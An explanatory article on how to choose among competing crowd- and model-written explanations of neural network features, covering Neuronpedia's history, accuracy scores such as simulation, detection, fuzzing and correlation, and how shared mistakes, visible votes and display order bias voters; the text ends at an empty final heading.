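# Voting Rules for Choosing Among Crowd-Written Explanations of Model Features

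## Features, explanations and the crowds that write them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network as it works. Much of this work relies on short descriptions, in ordinary language, of what one small part of a network responds to, such as "legal representation" or "browser developer tools". Different people and programs often describe the same part, and their descriptions can disagree. A website or research team that wants to display just one description can hold a vote to choose it.

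### Features and activations

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers. A feature is either a neuron, which is a single unit in a layer, or a direction, which is a fixed weighted mix of a layer's numbers. Either way, the feature has one number for each token, called its activation, which measures how strongly it responds there. For example, a feature that responds to American legislative bill numbers would have an activation near zero through most of a newspaper and a high one at the "HB" in "HB 477". Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) instead use "activation" to mean the whole output of a layer.

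Researchers began with neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a model has to represent more properties than it has dimensions. The common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's numbers as a much longer list, nearly all zeros, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Each position in the longer list is a feature, and researchers hope that each feature responds to one recognizable thing.

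In that paper, Haldar and colleagues asked Gemma 3, a Google model, to grade 1,600 news summaries, and recorded the 5,376 numbers in a late layer of the model just before it gave each grade. The sparse autoencoder turned these into 16,384 features. The result was sparse, as at most 152 features had a non-zero activation on any of the summaries for a given grading criterion.

### What an explanation looks like

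A list of activations means little to a human reader, so someone has to put it into words. The writer usually starts with a feature's top examples, the inputs on which it activates most strongly, and states in a phrase what they have in common. For example, the top examples of one Gemma 3 feature include a passage headed "The New Law (HB 477)", and the feature's explanation is "HB abbreviation". Other explanations are broader. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) draws a few at random from a smaller Google model, including "references to specific tech products and their features".

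The same paper examines the word "growing", on which four features were active. Two of them captured the "-ing" form of "grow". The example is deliberately clean. Usually more features are active at once, and some can't be sensibly interpreted.

An explanation makes predictions about text beyond the examples that prompted it. "HB abbreviation" implies that the feature will activate on "HB 12" in new text but not on "House Bill" written out in full. Because these predictions can be wrong, researchers can give an explanation an accuracy score, which measures how well it predicts the feature's activations.

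Other researchers use these phrases. Haldar and colleagues picked out the Gemma 3 features that tracked the quality of a summary and looked up their explanations on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The explanations referred to numbers and code, where one might have expected coherence or fluency. The features may really respond to numbers and code, or the explanations may be wrong, and someone who sees a single displayed phrase has no easy way to tell which.

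### The Neuronpedia game

Neuronpedia also hosted the main experiment in crowd-written explanations. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started the site in the summer of 2023. Earlier that year, OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. OpenAI published the results in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* and called the explanations imperfect. Lin combined this data with top examples from Neuroscope, a site by the researcher Neel Nanda.

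The first public version was a word game. Each puzzle was one neuron from layer 6 of GPT2-small, the smallest version of GPT-2, and the clues were its top examples. A player could vote for an existing explanation or write a new one. A language model scored each new explanation, and the player learned whether it had beaten the best score so far. Scoring each one cost about $0.24, which Lin paid himself, so he at first limited players to three new explanations a day, but soon raised the limit to ten.

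The game became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, and it expanded to include features from sparse autoencoders as well as neurons. In a second mode, players checked the accuracy of existing explanations. By the end of the beta period, players had written more than 3,000 explanations and verified more than 2,000, but had cast only a little over 500 votes.

By those figures, roughly five in six of the players' explanations would have had no votes even if every vote had gone to a different explanation, and some votes presumably went to GPT-4's explanations instead. No voting rule can do much with one ballot or none. Players evidently preferred writing to voting, or the game made writing more rewarding, but the totals don't show which.

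Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, reports that players wrote over 10,000 explanations in total, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Players who liked GPT-4's explanation could vote for it instead of writing their own, so they would tend to write when they thought they could do better. The even split therefore doesn't show that people and GPT-4 were equally good at explaining neurons. It does mean that about half the explanations players wrote failed to beat GPT-4's score. Either players misjudged the neurons fairly often or the scores were inaccurate, which is a real possibility because a language model did the scoring.

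Lin closed the game in early 2024. The original plan was to use the crowd's work to train models that explain neurons well, but he came to think this served only one part of one research question. He and the researcher Joseph Bloom turned the site into a general platform for interpretability research.

### Three explanations of one neuron

The pages from the game's first neurons are still instructive. Neuron 2339 in layer 6 of GPT2-small has three explanations on Neuronpedia, two from users and one from a language model:

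| Explanation | Writer | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| "the words related to election sistem: pick, poll, election, voting, selection" | a user | none |
| "the word 'pick' and its variants related to selections or choices" | GPT-4-turbo | none |
| "pick" | a user | none |

All three writers noticed the word "pick", but they disagree about how far the pattern extends. A few test sentences would distinguish their explanations. A high activation on "poll" in "the poll closed at nine" would support the first explanation and count against the other two. "She picked a card" would help test whether an explanation limited to the word "pick" is too narrow. Nobody has scored the three explanations, so a visitor can judge them only by their wording, which is a poor guide. For example, the first has a spelling mistake that might put voters off but has no bearing on what the neuron does.

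The second and third explanations are also similar, so voters who think the neuron is about "pick" might split between them and let the election explanation win. This is a risk when each person can vote for only one explanation.

### Who writes explanations now

Language models write nearly all explanations of features. By March 2025 Neuronpedia hosted more than 50 million explanations, according to Lin. Players of the game wrote about 10,000, or roughly one in every five thousand. Language models write most of them mainly because a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* calls it infeasible for people to interpret each one by hand.

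Price also favored machine-written explanations. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that its software could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with an open model, Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lower figure is less than a tenth of a cent per feature. Earlier methods would have cost around $200,000. EleutherAI also found the machines' explanations similar to people's, which fits the even split in the Neuronpedia game.

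The procedure resembles what players did. Neuronpedia's documentation page *SAE Features* describes showing GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 a feature's top examples and asking what the feature is about. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) introduced a variant that aims for shorter explanations and adds the output words the feature most promotes. Adding these words helps with features whose function is to make the model produce a particular next word.

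Machine-written explanations vary in quality. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* page, which lists recent results from one such method, has sensible entries like "browser developer tools" and one that is just the letter "M". For another feature, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was supposed to return three to twenty words, but it returned hundreds of words of deliberation that broke off before reaching an answer. The site stored all of it as the explanation.

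Work on machine-written explanations has continued through 2026. In January Neuronpedia was still adding them for Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 3. In May it began producing explanations and scores with natural language autoencoders, an Anthropic method for translating a model's internal numbers into English. Neuronpedia's home page now lets users search over 50 million features, by explanation text among other ways, so a bad explanation can make a feature harder to find.

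Some researchers now favor neurons again. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons can be described concisely after all. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found one contributing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. The same month, November 2026, Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons and 1.3 million "community explanations". Neuronpedia's *Introduction* credits the explanations to "community researchers". The total is more than a hundred times what the game's players produced, which suggests that software wrote most of them. If all 1.3 million belong to those neurons, at least 85% of the neurons still have no explanation from this source.

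Neuronpedia's documentation still invites users to vote for explanations and add their own, and Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) forbids attempts to abuse the voting system. Neither document gives a rule for using votes to choose which explanation to display.

Automated explanation still requires a rule for choosing among explanations, because models also produce competing ones. For one GPT2-small feature, Neuronpedia lists "words related to newness or the latest developments or additions" from GPT-3.5-Turbo and a GPT-4o-mini explanation about phrases that emphasize "new" or "latest". For a Llama 3.1 feature, it lists the one-word explanation "icon" from Gemini 2.0 Flash and a full sentence, requested by a user, from OpenAI's o4-mini that also mentions "Icon" as an attribute in code. Some features still have both a user's explanation and a model's. For example, another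 page lists a user's "street addresses or place names" and a longer GPT-4-turbo version that mentions state abbreviations.

Many features have only one explanation, so there is no choice to make. For example, Neuronpedia gives a single explanation, written by GPT-4o-mini, for a Llama feature about interpreting machine learning models. But feature pages have a button for generating a new explanation with a language model, so a second one is easy to get.

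### Candidates, ballots and rules

The vocabulary of elections fits this situation fairly well. The candidates are the explanations that could be displayed for a feature; the "pick" neuron has three. A ballot is what one voter submits, which might be a single candidate, a set of acceptable candidates or a ranking from best to worst. A voting rule is a procedure for choosing a winner from the ballots. The voters can be people or language models. In the first weeks of the game, Lin told players that the site would probably need ranked voting or multiple selections at some point.

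Voting on explanations differs greatly from a political election, such as one for mayor, which depends mostly on the voters' preferences. A feature's activations determine which explanation is better, regardless of how people vote. Each ballot is therefore evidence about the feature, and a voting rule is a way of combining evidence that may be mistaken.

That makes it possible to grade the voting rules. If every candidate explanation for a large set of features has an accuracy score, one measure is how often a rule's winner has the highest score. A second is the average gap between the winner's score and the best score available. The gap is more informative when two candidates are nearly the same. Displaying "pick" instead of GPT-4-turbo's version may lower the score very little, while displaying the election theory could lower it a lot if that theory is wrong.

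No published study appears to have compared voting rules on the same set of feature explanations, so there seems to be no direct evidence about which rule most often displays the most accurate explanation. The available evidence comes from the mathematics of voting, crowdsourcing tasks in which researchers already knew the right answers, and work on scoring explanations. The first two come from other settings, so their results have to be extended to feature explanations.

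## How the accuracy of an explanation is measured

Evaluating a voting rule requires a measure of explanation accuracy that doesn't depend on the votes. The choice of explanation can matter a good deal. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), who wanted to use Neuronpedia's explanations as training data, found in *SAEVerbalizer* that the explanations varied substantially in reliability. Researchers have devised many accuracy scores, which use different texts and penalize different errors, so two scores can rank the same explanations differently.

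### Precision and recall

An explanation can be tested as a classifier. A person or model given only the explanation reads each text and answers yes or no: will the feature activate on it? Recall is the share of activating texts that get a yes, and it is low when the explanation is too narrow. Precision is the share of yes answers that are correct, which is low when the explanation is too broad.

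EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that a researcher has 1,000 short texts, and 40 of them contain "stop". The feature activates on ten of the 40, six with "don't" and four with "won't", and always with the same strength. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to compare a correct explanation with a broad one and a narrow one:

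| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "stop" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

(The last two columns are scores that come up below.)

Many studies have shown people a feature's top examples and asked whether an explanation fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) that this procedure measures only recall. In the "stop" case, every activating text contains "stop", so raters would accept the broad explanation each time. It would tie with the correct explanation and beat the narrow one, even though 30 of its 40 yes answers are wrong. Raters never see those 30 texts, and neither do voters who see only top examples.

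### Simulation

In its 2023 work on GPT-2, OpenAI scored explanations by simulation. A language model, the simulator, received an explanation and a text and predicted the feature's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score was the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations, pooled over all the tokens in all the texts:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$$

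Here $a_i$ is the actual activation on token $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar p$ are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and a score near 0 means the predictions are of little use. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the score, so the simulator has to predict the pattern of the activations but not their scale.

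Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that most of OpenAI's explanations did badly, with only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scoring at least 0.8. They add that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at guessing patterns more than the quality of the explanation.

The choice of texts causes another problem. Most features activate rarely, so OpenAI mixed top examples with random texts to avoid scoring huge numbers of texts on which the feature is inactive. But random texts seldom include near misses, such as "stop" without "don't" or "won't". Suppose the researcher in the invented case scores explanations on the ten activating texts and ten random ones. About three times in four, none of the random texts will contain a misleading "stop", and the broad explanation will get a perfect correlation, while the narrow one will get about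 0.65.

Johnny Lin ran into a similar failure at Neuronpedia, which used OpenAI's scoring method in its game. If a neuron's top examples contained "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best explanation should have been "cat with a color before it", but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher. Lin thought the scoring neglected the context of a token. A lack of texts that mention cats without a color would explain only a tie between the two explanations. For the worse one to win, the simulator must also have made poorer predictions from the better one, perhaps by expecting activations on "blue" as well as "cat". Since players were trying to beat the top score, they had an incentive to leave out the color.

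Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reanalyzed 400 of OpenAI's neurons and found that GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160 on average. A rule that ignored the explanation and predicted the same activation on every token of the five top examples, and none anywhere else, averaged 0.227. The comparison isn't fair, because GPT-4 wasn't told which texts were the top examples. But it shows how much credit a scorer can get on such data by recognizing the right kind of text without identifying which word in it matters.

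### Detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI developed two scores that take less compute. In one, called detection, a language model reads the explanation and a batch of five texts, then picks the texts on which it expects the feature to activate. For each feature, EleutherAI drew five activating texts from each tenth of the activation range and added twenty random texts on which the feature was inactive. It included weaker activations because explanations written from top examples often fit only the strongest ones.

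Fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies the individual tokens on which a feature activates. The researchers mark some tokens in each text, sometimes the ones on which the feature activates and sometimes others, and the model uses the explanation to judge whether the marks are correct. An explanation that names the right word but omits its context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Identifying the right kind of text but the wrong word lowers an explanation's score less on detection than on fuzzing.

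Researchers often summarize either test by its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive cases the model accepts and the share of negative cases it rejects. Random guessing gives 0.5. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* puts the cost of scoring 100,000 features with a Llama model at $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, against $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. It also compares the scores with human ratings of 81 explanations. Fuzzing scores correlated best with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

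Balanced accuracy only lightly penalizes broad explanations of rare features. In the "stop" case, the broad explanation wrongly accepts 30 of the 990 inactive texts, or 3%, and still scores 0.98. The narrow explanation misses four of the ten activating texts and scores 0.80. EleutherAI recognized that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision and suggested taking them from texts that activate similar features.

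### Correlation over all inputs

A more thorough approach is to calculate the correlation over all available inputs, or a uniform random sample of them, instead of a set rich in top examples. The formula is the same as for simulation, but $i$ may stand for a whole text or image instead of a token.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared this score with 17 others, starting from an explanation that suited a neuron. In one test, they made the explanation too narrow by removing a random half of the inputs to which it applied. In the other, they made it too broad by adding an equal number of random inputs to which it should not apply. A reliable score should fall in both tests. Correlation over all inputs fell in more than 99% of cases in each. When the explanation became too broad, recall never fell, balanced accuracy fell in only 54% of cases, and correlation over a mix of top and random examples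 fell in only 60%. Precision fell in only 46% of cases when the explanation became too narrow.

They also tested each score on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, by checking how consistently it ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. Correlation over all inputs did best, with 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Recall got 0.67, and correlation on top and random examples got 0.66.

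In the "stop" case, the narrow explanation scores higher on correlation, 0.77 to 0.49, while the broad one scores higher on balanced accuracy. A voting rule that chose the narrow explanation would look better if scored by correlation and worse if scored by balanced accuracy. Which error is worse depends on the use, and someone searching for every feature that might involve "stop" may prefer the broad explanation. But correlation penalizes both errors, which makes it the better default for comparing voting rules. It also requires a lot of judging. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this would cost about $600 per explanation with human raters and no shortcuts, though language models can do it for less.

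### How stable the scores are

Even a well-chosen score can change when the researcher repeats the test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied two language models and changed one part of the scoring procedure at a time. They calculated the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. They treat a share below 0.5 as poor.

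With a new random set of examples from the same collection of texts, the share was about zero for simulation, and 0.18 and 0.07 for detection on the two models, so a feature that scored well on one set had little tendency to score well on the next. With reworded explanations, the share was much higher for simulation (0.86 and 0.93) and detection (0.82 and 0.93), but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. Fuzzing is therefore a poor standard for a contest with near-duplicates, since a change of wording could decide which of them counts as the most accurate.

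These figures compare different features, whereas voters choose between explanations of one feature. If a researcher scores all the candidate explanations on the same texts, an unrepresentative sample affects all of them, so their ranking could be more stable than their scores.

Chen has the most direct evidence on this point. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, to score 105 Neuronpedia explanations of 49 GPT-2 features on two sets of texts. The same explanation scored highest on both sets for 36 features, or 73%. Chance would give 48%, because most features had only two explanations. When Chen split each set in half, the best explanation differed between the halves for 25% of features in one set and 31% in the other. One set had only ten texts per feature, which is evidently too few to rank explanations with similar scores.

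Chen's main result is that, because of how Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests were built, a rule could score well on them without using the explanation. On 500 GPT-2 features, language models that read the explanations had a balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a rule that only counted the marked tokens reached 0.969. The rule worked because the negative examples had 3.6 marks on average and the positive ones 1.9, and Chen gave the rule the number of marks in the negatives. When Chen evened out the marks, the score of the one original scorer available for retesting, a Llama model, hardly changed, so that model had apparently not been exploiting the difference.

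A high fuzzing score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good. The flaw matters less for choosing between candidates, because all the explanations of a feature can be tested on the same marked texts. A scorer that relied on the marks would mostly make the candidates look more alike than they are. Scorers can use explanations properly. On texts that Chen built without the position and mark cues, Jev's average correlation was 0.331 using the real explanations and 0.013 using explanations from other features.

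The choice of scoring model may matter less than the choice of texts. In *C2R* (2026), a study of a training method for sparse autoencoders, GPT-5-mini predicted whether features would activate on new texts, and its answers matched people's 97.3% of the time. Its scores correlated with those of the larger GPT-5 at 0.81 to 0.94, but the two models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes.

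### What a feature causes

The scores so far concern when a feature activates. A feature also affects what the model writes next, which can differ from what activates it. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a feature that activates on words like "cat" and "kitten" but, when strengthened, makes the model more likely to write "cute" or "lovely". They scored explanations of the input and output sides separately. For the input side, a language model wrote prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not, which directly tests for explanations that are too broad. For the output side, they strengthened the feature and checked which words became more or less likely. The two explanations differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features that had reliable explanations of both sides.

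In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used a different test of output. They strengthened a feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then gave a second model the explanation and three sets of continuations and asked it to pick the set that the feature had influenced. Explanations written from top examples usually did worse on this test than explanations written from the feature's effects, but they predicted activations better. Explanations that drew on both kinds of evidence generally did best.

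Activation scores can undervalue a feature that has a clear effect on the model's output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a feature that makes a Gemma model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. *FADE* (2025) notes that activation-based and output-based measures often correlate, but this correlation doesn't establish that a feature causes what its explanation describes.

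The question put to voters therefore has to be clear. In Liu and colleagues' example, "words for cats" and "affectionate words" could both accurately describe the feature, and voters who choose different ones may not disagree about any fact. If the site asks what the feature responds to, explanations should be judged against the feature's activations, and "affectionate words" is the wrong answer.

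### Hit rate and shortfall

Once every candidate has an accuracy score, a researcher can calculate how often a voting rule elects the best one (its hit rate) and how much accuracy it loses on average (its shortfall). Take a test with $N$ features. For feature $j$, let $s_j(c)$ be the score of candidate $c$, let $b_j$ be the candidate with the highest score, and let $w_j$ be the winner under the voting rule. Then:

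$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{number of features with } s_j(w_j) = s_j(b_j)}{N}$$

and

$$\text{shortfall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl[s_j(b_j) - s_j(w_j)\bigr]$$

In the "stop" case, with correlation as the score, electing either wrong explanation is a miss, but electing the broad one lowers the score by 0.51 and electing the narrow one lowers it by only 0.23.

The two measures can rank voting rules differently. Suppose one rule elects the best candidate on eight features out of ten, and its winners on the other two score 0.40 below the best. Its hit rate is 80% and its average shortfall is 0.08. A second rule elects the best candidate on only five features, but its other winners score just 0.02 below the best, so its hit rate is 50% and its average shortfall is 0.01. The second rule is probably better for a site's visitors, because when it misses the best candidate, it still elects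 one that is nearly as accurate.

Errors in the scores affect both measures. If the scores put the wrong candidate first on a quarter of features, a voting rule that always elected the truly best one would appear to be wrong on that quarter. Noise also tends to exaggerate the shortfall, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Scoring the candidates on more texts reduces both problems. Those texts should be new to the people and models that wrote the explanations, or a candidate could score well just by describing the examples its writer saw.

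A hit rate also depends on the number of candidates. Choosing at random gives 50% with two candidates and 20% with five, so a fair comparison requires testing every voting rule on the same features with the same candidates.

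## What contributors and voters are shown

Combining several people's votes helps because people tend to make different mistakes. If one voter misreads an example and another overlooks a word, the rest can outvote them both. But if all the voters make the same mistake, no voting rule can correct it. How often that happens depends partly on what the site shows voters: sample texts, other people's explanations and votes, and the order in which candidates are listed.

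### Mistakes that voters share

Suppose a feature has two candidate explanations, and each voter picks the more accurate one 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a large group does much better than one person, as Condorcet's jury theorem predicts. But the same 70% could arise in another way. On one feature in five, the top examples are misleading and every voter picks the wrong explanation. On the other four, each voter is independently right 87.5% of the time. A majority vote then has these hit rates:

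| Voters | Independent mistakes | Misleading examples on one feature in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

In the last column, extra voters cannot raise the hit rate above 80%. They also make the errors harder to spot, because the vote is unanimous on the features where everyone is wrong. A site that treated a wide margin as a sign of reliability would rate those wrong answers as the most reliable.

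Top examples from a single dataset can mislead voters. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A voter who saw only the Quora sentences would have had good reason to choose "questions about the meaning of songs".

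Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets. But both also saw one in 82% of the sets from random directions in the model, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the study's four text collections. The annotators' agreement was therefore weak evidence about what a neuron does in general. They were also agreeing only that a pattern existed, which is easier than agreeing on what it was.

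Recent papers still report the problem seen in BERT. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists among the weaknesses of top examples that they can suggest plausible explanations for arbitrary directions. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that when a feature activates in several kinds of context, its explanation largely depends on which kind happens to appear among the top examples. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose explanation on Neuronpedia referred to web development instructions. Texts written to fit that explanation didn't activate the feature at all, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

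In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat agreement among three explanations written independently by language models as a sign of reliability, much as social scientists do when several people code the same interviews. They warn that the agreement may reflect shared biases, so they also compare three accuracy scores.

### A better sample of texts

Voters need to see some texts that activate the feature only weakly, because an explanation based on the top examples alone can miss part of what the feature responds to. In EleutherAI's tests, a Llama model given only the top examples of one feature wrote an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Given examples from the whole activation range, it wrote an explanation that also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample made the explanation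 worse. The top examples led to an explanation about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports median detection scores of 0.74 for samples from the whole range and 0.72 for top examples alone, across more than 500 features. The gain is small, and the food case suggests keeping the top examples and adding weaker ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this, with up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the non-zero activations, but up to 30 texts may be a lot to ask a volunteer to read.

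Voters also need to see near misses, such as "stop" without "don't" or "won't". Otherwise they can't tell a correct explanation from one that is too broad.

People can't be expected to identify near misses themselves. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts that resembled a feature's activating examples, and kept some that failed to activate it. Annotators who didn't know which texts activated the feature rated 79% of those that didn't "indistinguishable" from the activating examples, compared with 83% of those that did. The site therefore has to find such texts and display their activations. One source is texts that activate similar features, which EleutherAI suggested using for scoring. Texts on which the candidate explanations make different predictions would be better, because each one is evidence for some candidates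 and against others.

Some near misses are due to a flaw in the feature rather than in the explanation. Tian and colleagues found that 82 of 1,347 features with high automated interpretability scores activated on at most half of the new texts. No short explanation of such a feature is likely to be very accurate.

A sample full of near misses can make a good explanation look worse than it is. In their crowdsourcing study of image neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues chose images more often when the neuron's activation and a model's estimate of the explanation's fit were both far from average. This gave a similar error to uniform sampling with about a thirtieth as many images. They could correct for the uneven sampling in their calculations, but a voter looking at a page of examples can't, so the page should at least show how common each kind of text is.

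A voting system could also give each voter a different random sample, so that an unlucky draw misleads one person instead of everyone. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the draw can greatly affect simulation scores. Separate samples make it harder for voters to discuss a feature, since they see different texts. Separate samples also don't help if they all come from the same narrow source, which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several text collections.

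### Seeing other people's explanations

Players of the Neuronpedia game saw a neuron's existing explanations before writing their own. In the first weeks, some players worried about confirmation bias. One avoided looking at the explanations until forming an opinion, and proposed hiding them.

Johnny Lin acknowledged the risk but wanted to avoid duplicates. The site rejected only exact copies, so "banana" and "bananas" could both be candidates and split the vote. He considered having the server recognize a near-duplicate and count it as a vote for the existing explanation. But a check that was too loose could discard an excellent explanation that differed from a poor one by only a word or two.

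I think it's better to hide earlier explanations from contributors while they write. Any duplicates that result are easier to fix than the influence of an earlier explanation, because a site can group duplicates later but can't tell from a ballot whether an earlier explanation swayed the voter.

Duplicate explanations are also evidence for an idea when people write them independently. Four people writing "bananas" without seeing each other's work is close to four votes for that idea, but the evidence is much weaker if the last three had already seen "bananas" on the page.

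Contributors who must write before seeing the existing explanations spend time duplicating them, and those with nothing to add may leave without voting. A site could ask for a rough phrase first, then show the existing explanations and let the contributor either support one or submit the new phrase. It should keep the original phrase even if the contributor switches, as a record of what that person thought independently.

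### Seeing other people's votes

Visible vote counts can influence people even when the explanations themselves don't. The best evidence comes from randomized experiments on comments and songs, so it applies to explanations only by analogy.

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a five-month experiment on a social news site. They randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments one fake upvote or downvote and left the rest alone. The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and these comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect on average because other users corrected them.

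Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied 14,341 people on a music site with 48 songs by little-known bands. Some participants chose songs without seeing what others had downloaded. The rest were split into eight separate groups and saw download counts from their own group. The counts made popular songs more popular, and different songs became hits in different groups. The songs that did best among participants who saw no counts rarely did badly in these groups, and the songs that did worst rarely did well. If the same holds for explanations, showing votes would seldom make a terrible explanation win, but luck would often decide which of the decent ones did.

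Voters may herd less with explanations because they can check them against activations. They may also herd more, because a newcomer who finds a feature baffling may assume that earlier voters understood it.

A common hope is that early distortions wash out as more people take part. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, worked out when this is true for ratings between 0 and 1. In their model, people rate an item in turn, and each sees the average so far. Person $i$ gives the rating

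$$R_i = \lambda_i x + (1-\lambda_i) r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the person's own opinion, $x$ is the displayed average, and $\lambda_i$ is how far the person defers to it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If $\lambda_i$ doesn't depend on $x$, the average eventually settles at

$$R^* = \mu - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\lambda_i, r_i)}{1-\mathrm{E}[\lambda_i]}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of everyone's own opinions. When deference is unrelated to opinion, the covariance is zero and the ratings do correct themselves. But suppose half the raters think an explanation deserves 1 and ignore the average, while the other half think it deserves 0 and defer halfway. The true average is 0.5, but the displayed one settles at 0.67, and more ratings won't bring it down.

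How much people defer to the displayed average may also depend on how far it is from their own opinion. In that case there can be two stable outcomes, and a few early raters can determine which one occurs. Kontalexi and colleagues simulated 10,000 raters with polarized opinions and found that the same raters could reach either outcome, depending on the order in which they arrived.

Hiding the votes until a person has voted is the obvious remedy. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) describes an earlier comparison of two platforms, in which ratings tended to follow regular patterns when users couldn't see previous ratings. Hiding votes has few drawbacks. Voters can no longer see which features most need votes, but the site can show them this without revealing which candidate is ahead.

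### Order and exposure

An explanation can also gain votes just because more people see it. In a second version of the music experiment, the site sorted songs by downloads, and success became more unequal and less predictable. *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (2014) reports that display order alone could explain much of what researchers had attributed to social influence in an earlier experiment.

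The two effects are hard to separate on a live site. On Reddit, a vote changes both a post's visible score and its position, so even an experiment that plants random votes changes both. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) uses a joint statistical model to estimate the two effects separately. On a site that displays explanations, hiding the vote counts does not even out exposure if the leading candidate still appears at the top.

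The closest parallel to explanation voting is EteRNA, a game in which players design RNA molecules and vote on which designs a laboratory should make. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) describes a snowball effect in this voting. Players don't usually consider every design, so designs with early votes become more visible and collect more votes.

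Explanations submitted late are at a disadvantage even when voters read the whole list. Suppose an explanation has six votes when a better one is added, and 70% of later voters prefer the new one. The new explanation closes the gap by an average of 0.4 votes per voter, so it needs about 15 more voters to tie, and many features will never get that many.

The easiest remedy is to show each voter the candidates in a random order. This spreads the advantage of the top position among the candidates, but it doesn't make up for the votes that an explanation submitted late has missed. People who only want to read the best explanation would also find a shuffled list annoying, so the site can shuffle the voting page and leave the reading page sorted.

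To help explanations that are added late, the site has to record which candidates each voter saw. It can then compare two explanations using only the votes of people who saw both. In the example, this would put the new explanation ahead fairly quickly, but it would discard the first six votes. Procaccia and colleagues suggest a different method for EteRNA, in which voters compare pairs of designs and the site makes sure that each design is compared with several others. Covering every pair takes many votes, though. Five candidates make ten pairs, so three votes on each pair would take 30.

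### "None of these fits"

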